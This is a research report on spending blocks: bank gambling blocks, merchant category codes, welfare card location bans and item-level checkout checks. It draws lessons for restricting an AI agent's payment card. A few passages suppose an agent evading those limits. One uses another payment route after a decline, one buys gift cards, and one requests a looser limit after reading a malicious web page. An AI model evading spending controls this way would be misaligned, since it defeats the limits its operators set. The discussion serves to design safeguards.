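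## Bank data and surveys on gambling blocks

A card can enforce "no gambling" much more closely than "buy a black ink cartridge" because gambling has its own category codes. Many UK banks let customers block gambling on their own cards. Some customers later change their minds and look for a way around the block, so it has to withstand more deliberate attempts to evade it than the category rule on a typical company card.

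### How the blocks work

The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a UK charity, recommended that card providers let customers block gambling payments. Monzo's *Supporting people to self-exclude from gambling* (2018) describes the online bank's plan for a switch in its app that would block gambling payments online and in person. Starling, another online bank, introduced a block the same year.

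Hörnle, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *A Unique Position and a Difficult Challenge*, counted about 18 UK banks with a gambling block. A gambling company's card payment request should carry code 7995, and the bank declines requests with that code when the block is on. If the customer turns the block off, gambling payments work again only after a delay, which banks call a cooling-off period. Starling's delay is 48 hours, according to Retail Banker International's *What does your bank do to prevent gambling abuse?*, and most other banks with a block had the same delay in 2021.

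Besides checking the merchant category code, Monzo keeps a list of gambling merchants and adds new ones as it finds them, which can catch a merchant whose code is wrong.

GamCare, the charity that runs Britain's National Gambling Helpline, says in its guide *Everything You Need to Know About Bank Gambling Blocks* that blocks last indefinitely. But Hörnle and colleagues say a block may end when the bank replaces the card. A company that bans gambling on an agent's card should check that the ban carries over to a replacement card.

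Some banks also let customers cap their gambling spending over a rolling 30-day period. *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK research organization, counts about 19 UK firms with a block, four of which also offer a cap. Winnings don't restore the cap, so a customer who deposits £100 and wins it back has still used £100 of the cap. The team had earlier found some evidence that higher-risk gamblers choose a cap instead of a block, so offering a cap could leave them with less protection.

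UK law separately bars licensed gambling companies from accepting credit cards. The Financial Ombudsman, which settles disputes between UK customers and banks, has held that this rule binds the gambling company and not the card issuer. If an unlicensed site tries to charge a credit card, the rule doesn't require the issuer to decline the payment.

### Visa's rules for gambling codes

Under Visa's rules, an online merchant that takes bets must use code 7995 for every transaction, even if it earns more from something else. A merchant selling in person uses 7995 for gambling and another code for other sales. Visa also requires acquirers to stop payment companies that work for them from changing a gambling merchant's descriptor between payments.

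The table shows how a card that blocks only 7995 would treat several purchases if everyone followed these rules.

| Purchase | Code | Card that blocks only 7995 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on an overseas website | 7995 | Declined |
| Hat from a website that also takes bets | 7995 | Declined, even if the buyer wants the hat |
| Meal at a casino's restaurant | 5812 (restaurants) | Approved |
| Ticket from a government-owned US lottery | 7800 | Approved |
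| Chips at a licensed US online casino | 7801 | Approved |
| Bet at a licensed US horse or dog track | 7802 | Approved |

Codes 7800 to 7802 exist only in the US, and the last three merchants must be registered with Visa. A company that builds its own gambling block from a list of codes needs to include all four codes, or its agent could buy lottery tickets.

Visa also requires companies that convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency to use code 7995 when the customer is loading a gambling wallet, instead of 6051, the code for buying cryptocurrency to hold. But a customer can buy cryptocurrency under 6051, keep it in a private wallet and send it to a casino later. The issuer can't see that transfer, just as it can't see spending from other wallets.

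### How many people use them

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling bank transaction analysis, Part 1* (2021) examined Monzo's records and found that about 5 percent of the bank's customers used its gambling block. The Independent later reported that 50,000 customers had used it for the first time within six months.

Most users of the block may not have needed it to stop gambling. The researchers studied 4,087 Monzo customers who had turned it on, and 91 percent had no gambling payments in the data. Some may have stopped gambling because of the block, but earlier research found that many people turn it on to protect themselves from fraud. Hörnle and colleagues describe a thief who placed bets with a customer's stolen card, which a block could have stopped. For customers who want protection from fraud, the block is similar to a company's ban on gambling by its AI agent, because the cardholder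 doesn't want to get around it.

Many people who might benefit from gambling blocks don't know they exist. Heffron reports that almost six in ten respondents in research by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute had never heard of them. Heffron also describes a test of 11 current accounts, in which the block was much harder to find in some apps than in others.

The Behavioural Insights Team tested whether reminders would lead bank customers to use gambling controls. In November 2024, Danske Bank sent one of two messages about its controls to about 6,500 customers and no message to about 3,200 others. All had lost more than £150 to gambling in a recent four-week period, and none had a block. About 64 percent of recipients opened the message, but only 57 of the 9,701 customers across all three groups set a new block or cap over the next 12 weeks.

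Gambling deposits fell by an estimated 1.2 percent with one message and 3.0 percent with the other, compared with no message, but neither result was statistically significant. Because so few people set a control, the trial provides almost no evidence about the effect of a block once it is on. The researchers mainly blame the set-up process for the low uptake and recommend letting customers set and change the controls in the app without contacting staff. A company has less of this problem because it can put the block on an agent's card before the agent receives it.

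Figures on declined payments are larger but hard to interpret. Monzo blocked £9 million in gambling payments in 2024, according to GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone*. If Monzo blocked a customer's £50 deposit four times and the customer then used another bank's card, Monzo's total would rise by £200 even though the customer still gambled £50. The total also doesn't show how many declined purchases were false blocks, such as the hat from the betting site.

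### Spending before and after a block

The Monzo records give a better view of what happens when someone who gambles turns on a block. The researchers compared the week before and the week after for 353 customers:

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who gambled by card | 160 | 14 |
| Average gambling deposits per day | £22.90 | £1.00 |
| Customers who withdrew cash | 111 | 113 |
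| Average cash withdrawn per day | £4.20 | £5.00 |

Deposits fell by 96 percent, but this overstates the block's effect. Customers tended to turn the block on after a week of unusually high spending, and 102 of them gambled on the day they turned it on, so their spending would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The drop was about 86 percent when compared with their average over all the days on record, which was £6.90 a day. Even a drop of 86 percent suggests that the code identifies most gambling payments on a Monzo card.

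The code may not have failed for the 14 people who gambled afterward. Eleven customers in the sample turned the block off within a week, and some payments made before the block may have reached the account later. Other payments may have gone to merchants that Monzo didn't yet recognize as gambling companies.

Cash withdrawals rose by 80 pence a day. If customers had gambled all the extra cash, it would have replaced about 4 percent of the drop in deposits measured from the week before, or 14 percent measured from their usual level. The researchers found little sign of a shift to cash, but they couldn't see accounts at other banks or what customers did with money in a PayPal account. The true reduction in gambling could therefore be much smaller than the reduction on Monzo cards.

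### Routes around a block

Interviews and surveys can capture spending that one bank's records miss. Collings, Collard and Evans (2020), in *Bank card gambling blockers*, describe a University of Bristol review that combined bank data with more than 100 interviews and surveys of people with experience of gambling. They concluded that the technology works. However, between 15 and 35 percent of block users had found a way around the block, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's summary of the Bristol research.

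These findings are compatible, because a bank can decline every payment with code 7995 while the customer gambles by another method. This is leakage, which means restricted spending that continues through a route the restriction doesn't cover. The Bristol range counts people, so somebody who once bet £10 in cash counts the same as somebody who moved all their gambling to another bank. The table lists the main routes and what researchers have measured.

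| Route | Why the block misses it | Evidence on size |
|---|---|---|
| Card from another bank | The block covers one bank's cards | No separate figure |
| Cash | The bank sees only a withdrawal | Up 80 pence a day among 353 Monzo customers |
| Digital wallet | The load may carry the wallet's code | No separate figure |
| Bank transfer or direct debit | No category code | No separate figure |
| Cryptocurrency held privately | The purchase carries 6051 | No separate figure |
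| Site with a false code | The request looks like another business | Individual cases |
| Lottery ticket or scratch card in a shop | The sale may carry the shop's code | No separate figure |
| Purchases inside video games | The seller is a games company | No separate figure |

Bank of Ireland introduced a block in 2025 and reported that customers made 99 percent of gambling transactions with debit cards, according to SBC News (2025). The figure covers only the bank's card spending, so it shows that customers rarely used credit cards but not how often they used bank transfers. *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block* (Bond, 2025) describes work with seven current-account providers that includes closing gaps in how they identify gambling payments.

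Visa requires code 7995 for gambling sold in person, but the Behavioural Insights Team lists lottery tickets and scratch cards at some shops among the purchases that Danske Bank's block doesn't stop. If a shop rings up a ticket with the groceries, the issuer may receive one charge under the grocery code, so the card for office coffee and milk could pay for the ticket.

In one ombudsman case, a gambling company changed its merchant category code after a decline. A Halifax customer had put a gambling block on a card and then tried to deposit money with the company. Halifax declined the first requests because they carried the gambling code, 7995. The company sent new requests under a code for financial investments and securities, and these went through. Halifax had sent messages saying the payments were blocked, so the customer at first suspected a technical fault.

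The ombudsman didn't hold Halifax responsible for the false code, but ordered it to pay £500 in compensation because it should have noticed the customer's unusual spending, which included £35,000 sent to the company in two days. A business that relies on a category block may likewise be unable to recover a payment from its issuer if the merchant lied about its category.

A company's own server could counter this trick by listing any merchant whose request fails under 7995 and declining later requests from the same identifier or name, whatever code they carry. The rule would sometimes block a legitimate purchase, such as a meal from a casino that uses one name for everything. It would also fail if the merchant switched to a different account.

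### Products that may not count as gambling

In other cases, people may honestly disagree about whether a product is gambling. A binary option, for example, pays a fixed sum if a share price or exchange rate moves a certain way. Brokers have sold these contracts as investments, but Hörnle and colleagues note that UK firms can't get a financial license to offer them and that one could see them as unlicensed betting.

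The label affected how much fraud victims got back. One customer lost about £100,000 to an unregulated binary options broker, and the ombudsman ordered Halifax to refund half because it should have spotted a likely investment scam. Another customer paid £34,000 to an unlicensed online casino that wouldn't let them withdraw their balance, and their bank refunded none of it.

It is also unclear whether a gambling block would stop payments to prediction markets, where customers trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. People dispute whether this is gambling or finance. If the acquirer treats the market as betting, its requests should carry a gambling code and be blocked, but if the acquirer treats it as a financial exchange, they would carry a financial code and pass.

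A company can keep its agent off these sites however they are classified. It can block both kinds of code, as Ramp does when it bars agents from gambling merchants and securities brokers, or block the sites by name. An allow-list of office-supply and electronics stores would also exclude them.

### Why the delay may matter as much as the code

The easiest way around a gambling block is to turn it off. Of the 385 Monzo customers who gambled and used the block, 138 turned it off at least once during the recorded period, and 106 of those left it off for more than 30 days. The rate was higher among the heaviest gamblers, at 43 of 101. Only 20 of the 3,702 block users who didn't gamble ever turned it off.

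A delay gives the customer time to reconsider before gambling payments resume. Without one, someone who wanted to bet could remove the block in a few seconds, however accurately merchants used code 7995. Hörnle and colleagues found that more general controls, such as freezing a card or blocking all online payments, had no such delay.

After Monzo raised the maximum delay to a year, the average delay customers chose rose from three months to ten, according to GamCare. This suggests that many people who set a block wanted more than 48 hours of protection from their own later decisions. It doesn't show that they gambled less, because a longer delay may push some of them to gamble from an account at another bank.

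The Monzo comparison can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of declining payments. That would require a trial that gave some customers a short delay and others a long one, with records from all their accounts. Such a trial would be hard to arrange because UK banks don't routinely share a customer's spending with each other.

### From a gambler's card to an agent's card

A person who sets a gambling block and later tries to bet has conflicting intentions, and the block enforces the earlier one. The company sets the rule on an agent's card, and the agent does the buying. The agent has no craving to gamble, so the Bristol figure of 15 to 35 percent is a poor estimate of how many agents would get around a block.

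A bank can't stop its customer from opening an account elsewhere, but a company can give its agent one card and no access to cash, wallets or bank transfers. If the agent does have another way to pay, it might use it after a decline to finish its task, just as a customer blocked by one bank can gamble with an account at another.

The Monzo results are probably close to the best that a category rule can achieve. A gambling ban applies to a type of merchant, which a code can identify, and Visa's rule for online betting sites covers everything they sell. A company shouldn't expect an 86 percent drop in unwanted purchases from a rule that allows office supplies but not gift cards, because that rule depends on the product, and an ordinary shop's code doesn't cover everything the shop sells.

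A delay could still help by giving somebody time to review a request for a looser limit. Without that review, an agent that made the request because of a malicious web page could use the new limit as soon as the delay ended, whereas a gambler might lose interest after two days. The company could apply stricter rules at once but hold any loosening until a second person approves it. This would slow the correction of false blocks. If an agent needs to pay to charge a van at a station with the wrong merchant code, for example, a 48-hour wait could leave the driver stranded.

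## Government audits of location bans on welfare cash cards

The government sets the limits on a US welfare card and a family spends the money, much as a company sets the limits on an agent's card. Auditors have searched welfare card payment records for purchases and cash withdrawals at banned places.

The cards carry benefits from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a federal program that funds cash aid for low-income families with children. Most states load the money onto an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card, often the same card that holds a family's food benefits. Families can spend food benefits only on eligible food at authorized shops, while the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services lists clothing, shelter, utilities and personal care items among the uses of cash aid. In most states, families can also withdraw the cash aid at an ATM.

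In February 2012, after news reports of withdrawals at casinos, Congress required every state to have policies that prevent TANF card transactions at liquor stores, casinos and adult-entertainment venues. A state that fails to do so can lose up to 5 percent of its federal grant. *TANF Electronic Benefit Cards* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains that the ban defines a liquor store as a shop that sells only or mainly alcohol and exempts grocery stores that also sell it. The federal rule therefore allows a recipient to buy a $12 bottle of wine with the card at a supermarket, but bans a $100 withdrawal for rent from a machine in a liquor store.

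### How states enforce the ban

CLASP (2022), an anti-poverty organization, describes three ways to enforce location bans: blocking cards through a central list, making businesses block them, and penalizing recipients. Texas used a fourth, admitting only certain shops to its EBT system. GAO reviewed ten states before the federal rule took effect and found examples of all four.

| Approach | Example in 2012 | Main weakness |
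|---|---|---|
| Central list of blocked machines | California disabled about 6,300 of the 35,400 cash machines that had handled EBT cards | The state could find a machine only after someone had used a card there |
| Duty on businesses | Washington could suspend the license of a bar or gambling business that accepted the cards | Small shops might not know the rule, and a business could switch its machine back on |
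| Approved shops only | Texas admitted shops authorized for food benefits, and others with no more than 10 percent of revenue from alcohol, gambling and other entertainment | An approved shop could still sell alcohol |
| Penalties | Massachusetts required recipients to repay money spent on alcohol, tobacco or lottery tickets, and could fine shops | The state had no final plan for enforcement and couldn't see what people bought |

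California's list took a lot of manual work. Officials searched payment records for words such as "beer" and "tattoo", looked up the businesses online and sent the confirmed ones to the company that ran the card system. That company then asked payment processors to disable the machines at those businesses. By March 2012 it hadn't blocked any shop terminals, because many shops across the country shared terminal numbers and blocking one number could have stopped the card at an ordinary shop in another state.

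Some states distribute aid on prepaid cards with a Visa or Mastercard logo, which resemble an agent's card more closely. *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Program, State Reporting On Policies* (2016), the Administration for Children and Families' final rule on the ban, mentions states that block merchant category codes on these cards. A card vendor told GAO that such a block could work for purchases but not for withdrawals, because every cash machine, whether in a casino or a bank, carries the code for a financial institution.

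Two states checked whether their casino blocks worked. Pennsylvania sent staff with working cards to three casinos. Some machines still accepted the cards and had to be blocked afterward. In Michigan, officials found $87,340 in EBT transactions at one casino. After the casinos had their machines blocked, six searches of the records found no more EBT transactions at any casino. Blocking a known machine evidently works, but neither check could show whether people withdrew the money elsewhere and took it to the casino.

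The 2016 rule tightened enforcement by requiring states, where feasible, to do more than notify recipients. A notice is still enough for purchases in other states and for benefits paid into a recipient's own bank account. The rule doesn't cover online purchases, because the law refers to physical places. The audits therefore provide almost no evidence about online shops, where an agent would do most of its buying.

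### Missing names and addresses

GAO also tested whether states could use their payment records to identify banned locations. It randomly sampled four states' transactions from October 2009 to September 2010 and tried to match the addresses to a Census Bureau database.

| State | Transactions with a complete address | Transactions matched to a standard address |
|---|---|---|
| California | Most | Under 21% |
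| Florida | Most | Under 14% |
| New York | About 71% | At most about 24% |
| Texas | About 30% | At most about 21% |

California officials said transaction records sometimes gave the address of a retailer's head office instead of the shop's. Of the transactions GAO examined, 45 percent included a merchant name. The share ranged from 30 percent in Texas to 90 percent in Florida. Searching merchant names for "casino" would therefore miss any casino whose name wasn't recorded. GAO concluded that the most practical methods might be those that don't depend on these records, such as the duty Washington places on businesses.

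An agent's card has better data, since Visa and Mastercard require a merchant name and category code with each purchase. But GAO's results suggest that a message format can include a field without that field containing useful information. EBT messages follow an international standard, but California officials said that several companies relaying the messages applied it inconsistently.

### How many transactions took place at banned locations

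Kansas Legislative Post Audit's *Reviewing Temporary Assistance for Needy Families' Eligibility Processes and Spending, Part 1* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The auditors searched nearly 660,000 transactions from October 2022 to September 2024 for words such as "liquor" and "casino". They found 227 cash withdrawals, totaling about $23,000, at places linked to alcohol, gambling, tobacco, racing or tattoos. The withdrawals were made with 122 of 11,703 active cards, or about 1 percent. One recipient withdrew nearly $1,800 at a casino in six transactions.

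Missouri has had two audits. KBIA, a public radio station, reported in 2013 that the first found about $261,000 in spending at gambling, alcohol, tobacco and adult businesses, out of $96 million in benefits. The second audit (Missouri State Auditor, 2018) found that the state had stopped reviewing transactions for 15 months. In that time, recipients made about 1,400 transactions at roughly 100 places that the state later identified as banned. Some of those transactions would have failed if the state had kept its list up to date.

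Other figures come from state monitoring. The State of Tennessee's *TANF EBT Card Transaction Monitoring* gives the share of transactions at suspected locations, including some where the state hasn't yet confirmed a violation. Goodwill's *New TANF Provision to Address EBT Card Abuse Draws Praise, Raises Concerns* cites a finding from the few states that had studied the question by then.

| Source | Share at banned or suspected places | Share of what |
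|---|---|---|
| Kansas Legislative Post Audit | 0.03% | Transactions |
| KBIA, on Missouri's first audit | 0.27% | Dollars |
| Missouri State Auditor | About 0.14%, if the state paid benefits evenly over 2016 and 2017 | Dollars |
| State of Tennessee | 0.138% | Transactions |
| Goodwill | Under 0.1% | Transactions |

All five shares are well below 1 percent, but they don't show which state has the best controls. The states ban different places, and the Kansas count includes only withdrawals at places whose names suggest they are banned. The Kansas auditors say their search would miss a liquor store called "Jack's", for example.

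The shares also don't measure how often a block fails, because that depends on how many times people tried to use a card at a banned place. If 227 withdrawals went through at such places in Kansas, the blocks would have stopped 77 percent of 1,000 attempts but only 9 percent of 250. Counting declined requests wouldn't fully solve this, because recipients often don't know a location is blocked and try several times, as the Missouri Department of Social Services notes.

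The New York State Comptroller's *Use of Electronic Benefit Cards at Prohibited Locations* (2017) examined repeated card use at banned places. Among about 37 million transactions, the auditors found 15 recipients with 20 or more at such places. One had made 71, totaling more than $3,360. The auditors judged the state's monitoring adequate but recommended looking for repeated violations at the same location. A similar search could help a company, since an agent that misunderstands a rule may break it many times at one seller.

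### Costs and wrongly blocked withdrawals

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of enforcing the ban. The Administration for Children and Families estimated that the annual reports would cost states about $54,000 in total, but that figure excludes finding banned places, blocking machines and handling appeals. Some commenters on the rule warned that states would pay for enforcement with money meant for families. Before the law passed, Florida and New York reviewed their own records and decided that a ban would cover too few transactions to be worth its cost.

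The $23,000 in Kansas comes to about $11,500 a year, compared with the $9 million the state spent on cash aid in 2025. Kansas has two employees who routinely monitor EBT transactions for fraud and misuse. Their pay is probably several times $11,500, although they also look for other problems, such as stolen cards. Blocking a withdrawal wouldn't save the state money either, because the recipient keeps the benefit and can withdraw it elsewhere.

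A central list can also block the wrong places. California turned some liquor stores' machines back on, in some cases because the owner had since been authorized to accept food benefits. Washington's gambling rules at first covered the claw machines that children use to win toys, which could have made a business with one a banned location. Officials then changed the definition.

A block does the most harm where a family has few other places to get cash. GAO notes that in some rural or low-income areas, the only access point may be a grocery store, a bank or even a liquor store. Under the 2016 rule, a state can't exempt the liquor store for this reason and is supposed to provide other access points instead.

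None of these auditors counted the legitimate purchases and withdrawals that a ban stopped. They looked for money spent in prohibited places, and a mother who couldn't withdraw her rent money would not show up in that search. A company that reviews only its agent's completed purchases would also miss the legitimate ones that its restrictions blocked.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that taxpayers fund the aid for a purpose, which the state should protect. GAO writes that misuse deprives families of needed help and damages public trust in the program. The Administration for Children and Families says that restrictions remind recipients to spend the money on basic needs. On this view, a ban can be worthwhile even if few people break it.

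Some supporters want broader limits. Espy (2026), in *DeSantis seeks to limit EBT, TANF purchases to essential needs*, reports that Florida's governor is working with the Trump administration on a plan to restrict certain benefits, on the grounds that taxpayer-funded aid should pay only for essentials. Florida had no restrictions of its own when GAO reviewed it in 2012. In *Safeguarding TANF Assistance*, federal officials Swegle and Adams (2026) distinguish location restrictions from purchase restrictions and cite Florida, Georgia and Texas as states that have gone beyond the federal minimum.

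Critics say the bans stigmatize families to prevent a rare problem. According to Goodwill, advocacy groups pointed out that a liquor store may have the closest or cheapest cash machine for someone withdrawing rent money. CLASP wanted rules that recipients could easily follow and cashiers wouldn't have to enforce. California law barred welfare officials from trying to "dictate how any recipient shall expend the aid".

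The restrictions can also make a card less useful for other money. CLASP's *Recommended Standards for TANF Payment Card Contracts* (2022) explains that some advocates wanted recipients without bank accounts to receive wages on the same card. They dropped the idea because separating restricted benefits from a person's own money would be burdensome. A company that puts two budgets with different rules on one agent card would have a similar problem.

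The low shares in the audits support the critics' claim that few transactions take place at banned locations. They don't show that few recipients spend aid on alcohol or gambling, because the audits would miss most of that spending if people paid in cash.

### Cash gets around a ban on places

Once a recipient withdraws cash, the card system no longer knows where it goes. Suppose a recipient takes out $100. The audits would treat the withdrawal as follows:

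| Where the recipient withdraws the $100 | What it pays for | Does an audit of locations flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Rent | No |
| Bank | Whisky | No |
| Liquor store | Rent | Yes |
| Liquor store | Whisky | Yes |

In all four cases, the audit's result depends only on where the cash was withdrawn. The audit misses the whisky bought with cash from the bank and flags the rent paid with cash from the liquor store. More accurate merchant data wouldn't correct either mistake. Kansas Legislative Post Audit reports that the state's cards reject banned items such as cigarettes at the checkout, but that recipients can get around this by withdrawing cash.

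States have good reasons to keep cash available, since many landlords don't take cards. A Massachusetts commission considered limiting cash withdrawals to half of a recipient's monthly benefit or banning them. It rejected both options because they could make it harder to pay rent and lead recipients to sell their cards for cash. The Administration for Children and Families' later guidance, *TANF-ACF-PI-2016-02* (2016), urges states to minimize limits on the number and size of withdrawals.

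An AI agent rarely needs cash, so a company can block withdrawals with little inconvenience. But an agent can also get around a card's limits by buying gift cards or adding money to a digital wallet.

### Australia's move toward blocking products

Australia's BasicsCard, introduced in 2008, can't be used to withdraw cash and works only at shops the government has approved. Those shops agree not to accept it for alcohol, tobacco, pornography or gambling, so staff have to recognize banned items at the till.

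The Cashless Debit Card, which began as a trial in 2016, worked at far more shops. In the first trial areas it held 80 percent of a person's welfare payments, and the rest went into an ordinary bank account. The card blocked businesses that mainly sold alcohol or offered gambling, but blocking shops that sold both groceries and alcohol would have stopped people from buying food there. The government then introduced product-level blocking at some of these shops, which let the payment system refuse the card for a banned item and still accept it for groceries. The SmartCard, which replaced the Cashless Debit Card in 2023 for people who remained on restricted payments, also uses product-level blocking.

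The evidence on whether these restrictions work is weak. Australia's national auditor concluded in 2018 that poor monitoring and evaluation made it difficult to tell whether the Cashless Debit Card trial had reduced social harm. Evaluators also heard about people trading goods for cash and about cards that failed for ordinary purchases, but these accounts don't show how common either problem was. Blocking products also doesn't control what happens after the sale, since a cardholder can buy $50 of groceries, sell them to a neighbor for $40 and spend the cash on alcohol.

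## Checkout systems that test each item for eligibility

Australia's product-level blocking depends on shops whose tills can distinguish whisky from groceries before the customer pays. Three US payment systems also check each product at checkout against a list of what the card may buy. Two deliver food benefits, and the third handles tax-free accounts for medical expenses.

### WIC and its approved products

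WIC, the Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children, mostly provides set quantities of particular foods instead of a sum of money. A family's card might cover one gallon of 1 percent milk and a jar of peanut butter for the month.

Each state decides which products count. Virginia Department of Health's *WIC Retailers* describes the approved product list as a file that sorts foods by category and identifies each one by its barcode number or by a price look-up code, the short number on loose produce. Shops download the file to their tills. A purchase then works like this:

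1. The cashier scans the products, and the shopper enters a PIN for the WIC card.
2. The till reads the family's remaining quantities, either online or from a chip on the card, as *Delivering WIC Food Benefits via EBT* explains.
3. The till compares each product with the state's list and the family's balance.
4. The shopper sees what WIC will cover and confirms the payment. Idaho WIC (2026) tells shoppers to check this "mid-receipt" first, then pay for anything left over or put it back.

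The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) specification for WIC payment messages includes fields for product codes and benefit balances, which ordinary card authorizations lack.

These systems can distinguish between similar products. In an example from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), a family with a WIC balance for 1 percent or fat-free milk can't use the card for 2 percent or whole milk. Cashiers can't override the system, even if they think it is wrong. Montana's health department (DPHHS) tells shops and shoppers to send the barcode of a disputed item to the WIC program for review.

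Like any allow-list, the product list causes a false block when it omits an eligible item. In 2021 Missouri's list had barcodes for single containers of infant formula but not for whole cases (Missouri DHSS, 2021), so scanning a case would fail. Fresh produce sometimes fails to scan too. Maine WIC points to a shopping app with a button for reporting refused items. State guidance like this covers why items fail but doesn't include a rate of wrong refusals.

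Maine also requires cashiers to scan the barcode on the product itself, never one from a sheet or a phone. Otherwise a cashier could scan the code for approved milk while the customer took something else.

### SNAP and the shop's own flags

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is much larger, with more than 35 million recipients. It gives households money for food, and until 2026 they could spend it on any food or drink except alcohol, hot meals and a few other items.

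Each shop marks the eligible products in its own system. The till adds up the marked items and charges that amount to the household's EBT card. If the shop has marked a bottle of vitamins as food by mistake, the card will pay for it. SNAP's official payment error rate doesn't measure mistakes like this, because it counts errors in how much benefit a household receives.

### Health accounts and the 90 percent rule

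A health flexible spending account (FSA) lets an employee set aside untaxed pay for medical costs. The employer's plan has to substantiate each claim, which means confirming that the money paid for medical care. In a notice, the IRS (2006), the US tax authority, explained how a plan could do this at checkout with an inventory information approval system.

Paya's *What is an Inventory Information Approval System (IIAS)* describes shop software that identifies eligible products by barcode, adds the required health information to the payment request, and keeps records for an IRS audit. The request includes a subtotal for the eligible items, so the issuer can approve that amount without knowing which products are being bought.

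The industry body SIGIS sets the standard for these systems. It incorporated in 2007, according to Drug Topics' *Retailers get assistance meeting IRS requirements for IIAS transactions* (2007). SIGIS also supplies a list of eligible products, which shops must download and apply at least every 30 days, according to *SIG-IS Eligible Product List Access*, a help page from the till software supplier FSI.

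The IRS also decided that a pharmacy's category code wasn't enough to show that a purchase was medical. Under a notice reproduced in SIGIS's *Program Comparison*, stores with the pharmacy code could accept FSA cards after 2008 only if they installed an inventory system or showed that at least 90 percent of their gross receipts came from medical items. Each branch of a chain has to meet the 90 percent test separately.

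The exception allows some purchases unrelated to health. A pharmacy with $1 million in annual receipts could earn up to $100,000 from snacks, cosmetics and greeting cards and still qualify. Without an item check, an FSA card could pay for any of these items, although the plan might ask for a receipt later. Plans can look up qualifying stores in SIGIS's *Merchants Registered Under IRS 90% Rule* (2021), but SIGIS doesn't guarantee that the register is accurate.

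Some pharmacies used the exception to avoid paying for a new till system, according to Shuey and Williams's *Inventory information approval system certification and flexible spending account purchases* (2010). Pharmacists also complained that the rules disrupted FSA card payments, Drug Topics reported in *NCPA urges IRS to act on FSA rules*.

Unlike an FSA plan, which has to check claims, the bank that holds a health savings account (HSA) doesn't have to verify that each purchase is medical, though it may restrict the card. The account belongs to the individual, who settles any tax owed with the IRS afterward. An owner who spends $20 on groceries generally owes income tax on the $20, plus a 20 percent penalty if under 65. For someone under 65 in the 22 percent tax bracket, the total is $8.40.

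### A $25 basket on three cards

Suppose a shopper buys five items at a supermarket that accepts all these cards. The family's WIC balance includes 1 percent milk. Utah is one of the states that stopped SNAP from paying for soft drinks in 2026. The prices are illustrative and exclude sales tax.

| Item | Price | WIC | SNAP, no state restriction | SNAP in Utah | Health FSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
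| 1 percent milk | $4 | Pays | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Ground coffee | $8 | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Cola | $2 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bandages | $5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Dish soap | $6 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Card pays** | | **$4** | **$14** | **$12** | **$5** |
| **Left to pay** | | **$21** | **$11** | **$13** | **$20** |

A shopper in Utah with all three cards could use WIC for the milk, SNAP for the coffee and the FSA for the bandages. That covers $17 and leaves $8 for the cola and dish soap. If the shopper picked up whole milk by mistake, WIC would not pay for it.

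The full $25 would go through on an agent's card limited to grocery stores. It might also go through on an FSA card at a pharmacy that relied on the 90 percent rule, if the pharmacy sold all five items.

### The 2026 limits on soft drinks and candy

For years USDA refused states' requests to remove unhealthy foods from SNAP, but in 2025 it began approving them. By July 2026 it had approved restrictions in 23 states (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare*). On June 22 a federal court overturned the approvals for five of those states, including three where the restrictions had already begun.

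Higham (2026) reported in *Map shows states with SNAP benefit restrictions as more rules come in* that twelve states had restrictions in force in early November. In *SNAP benefits update*, Blake (2026) counted 19 states, including seven whose rules start in 2027 or 2028. One of these is Nebraska, which won a new approval after the court ruling. A class action filed on November 18 challenges the restrictions in 18 states.

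All 12 states restrict soft drinks or other sweetened drinks, and ten also restrict candy, according to USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*. But the states define these products differently. Under Idaho's rule, a plain milk-chocolate bar is candy, but a chocolate-covered cookie bar isn't because it contains flour. SNAP pays for both in Utah and neither in Arkansas, according to NACS's *SNAP Restrictions Raise Implementation Questions*. In an example from Brown and Muradyants (2026), SNAP covers a chocolate-covered granola bar in Idaho and Louisiana but not in Oklahoma. For drinks, the sugar threshold is 5 grams in Texas and 10 grams per 8 ounces in Montana.

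A chain that operates in several states therefore needs a separate flag for each product in each state. *SNAP Restriction Waivers*, by the convenience store trade association NACS, counts more than 650,000 food and drink products that someone now has to evaluate. The supermarket trade group FMI says shops must mark 21,000 or more products per state as restricted, according to BakeryandSnacks' *USDA ‘two-strikes’ rule on sweets sales threatens retailers accepting food assistance payments* (2026). A shop that marked 99.9 percent of those correctly would still have about 21 wrong flags.

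Oklahoma and Nebraska sent retailers lists of restricted barcodes, but the lists might not have covered every banned product. Retailers also made their own lists, which FMI (2025) asked the states and USDA to review.

For online orders, the state rules that apply depend on where the order is filled. Under USDA's *Clarifications on Food Restriction Waivers and Retailer Compliance* (2025), an order from a walk-in store follows the rules of the store's state, while an order from a warehouse follows the rules of the state that issued the card, which the retailer can identify from the card number. Suppose a shopper with an Indiana card orders candy from a retailer in Illinois, which has no restrictions. The card would work if a local store filled the order but fail if a warehouse did, and the shopper might not know which to expect.

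USDA gives shops 90 days to adjust, then sends undercover investigators to try to buy restricted products. A first violation brings a warning letter. After a second, USDA can remove the shop from SNAP until it reapplies and promises to comply. The memo describes no similar test for shops that wrongly refuse eligible food. Shops therefore have a reason to block products they aren't sure about, such as a flavored sparkling water with an unclear label.

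### What retailers and shoppers experienced

A week after the SNAP restrictions took effect, the National Grocers Association and NACS (2026) told USDA that their members in five states were having practical difficulties. In a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Rural Blog (2026), the chief executive of B&R Stores, a grocery chain, described lines forming while clerks told longtime customers that they could no longer buy soda or candy with SNAP.

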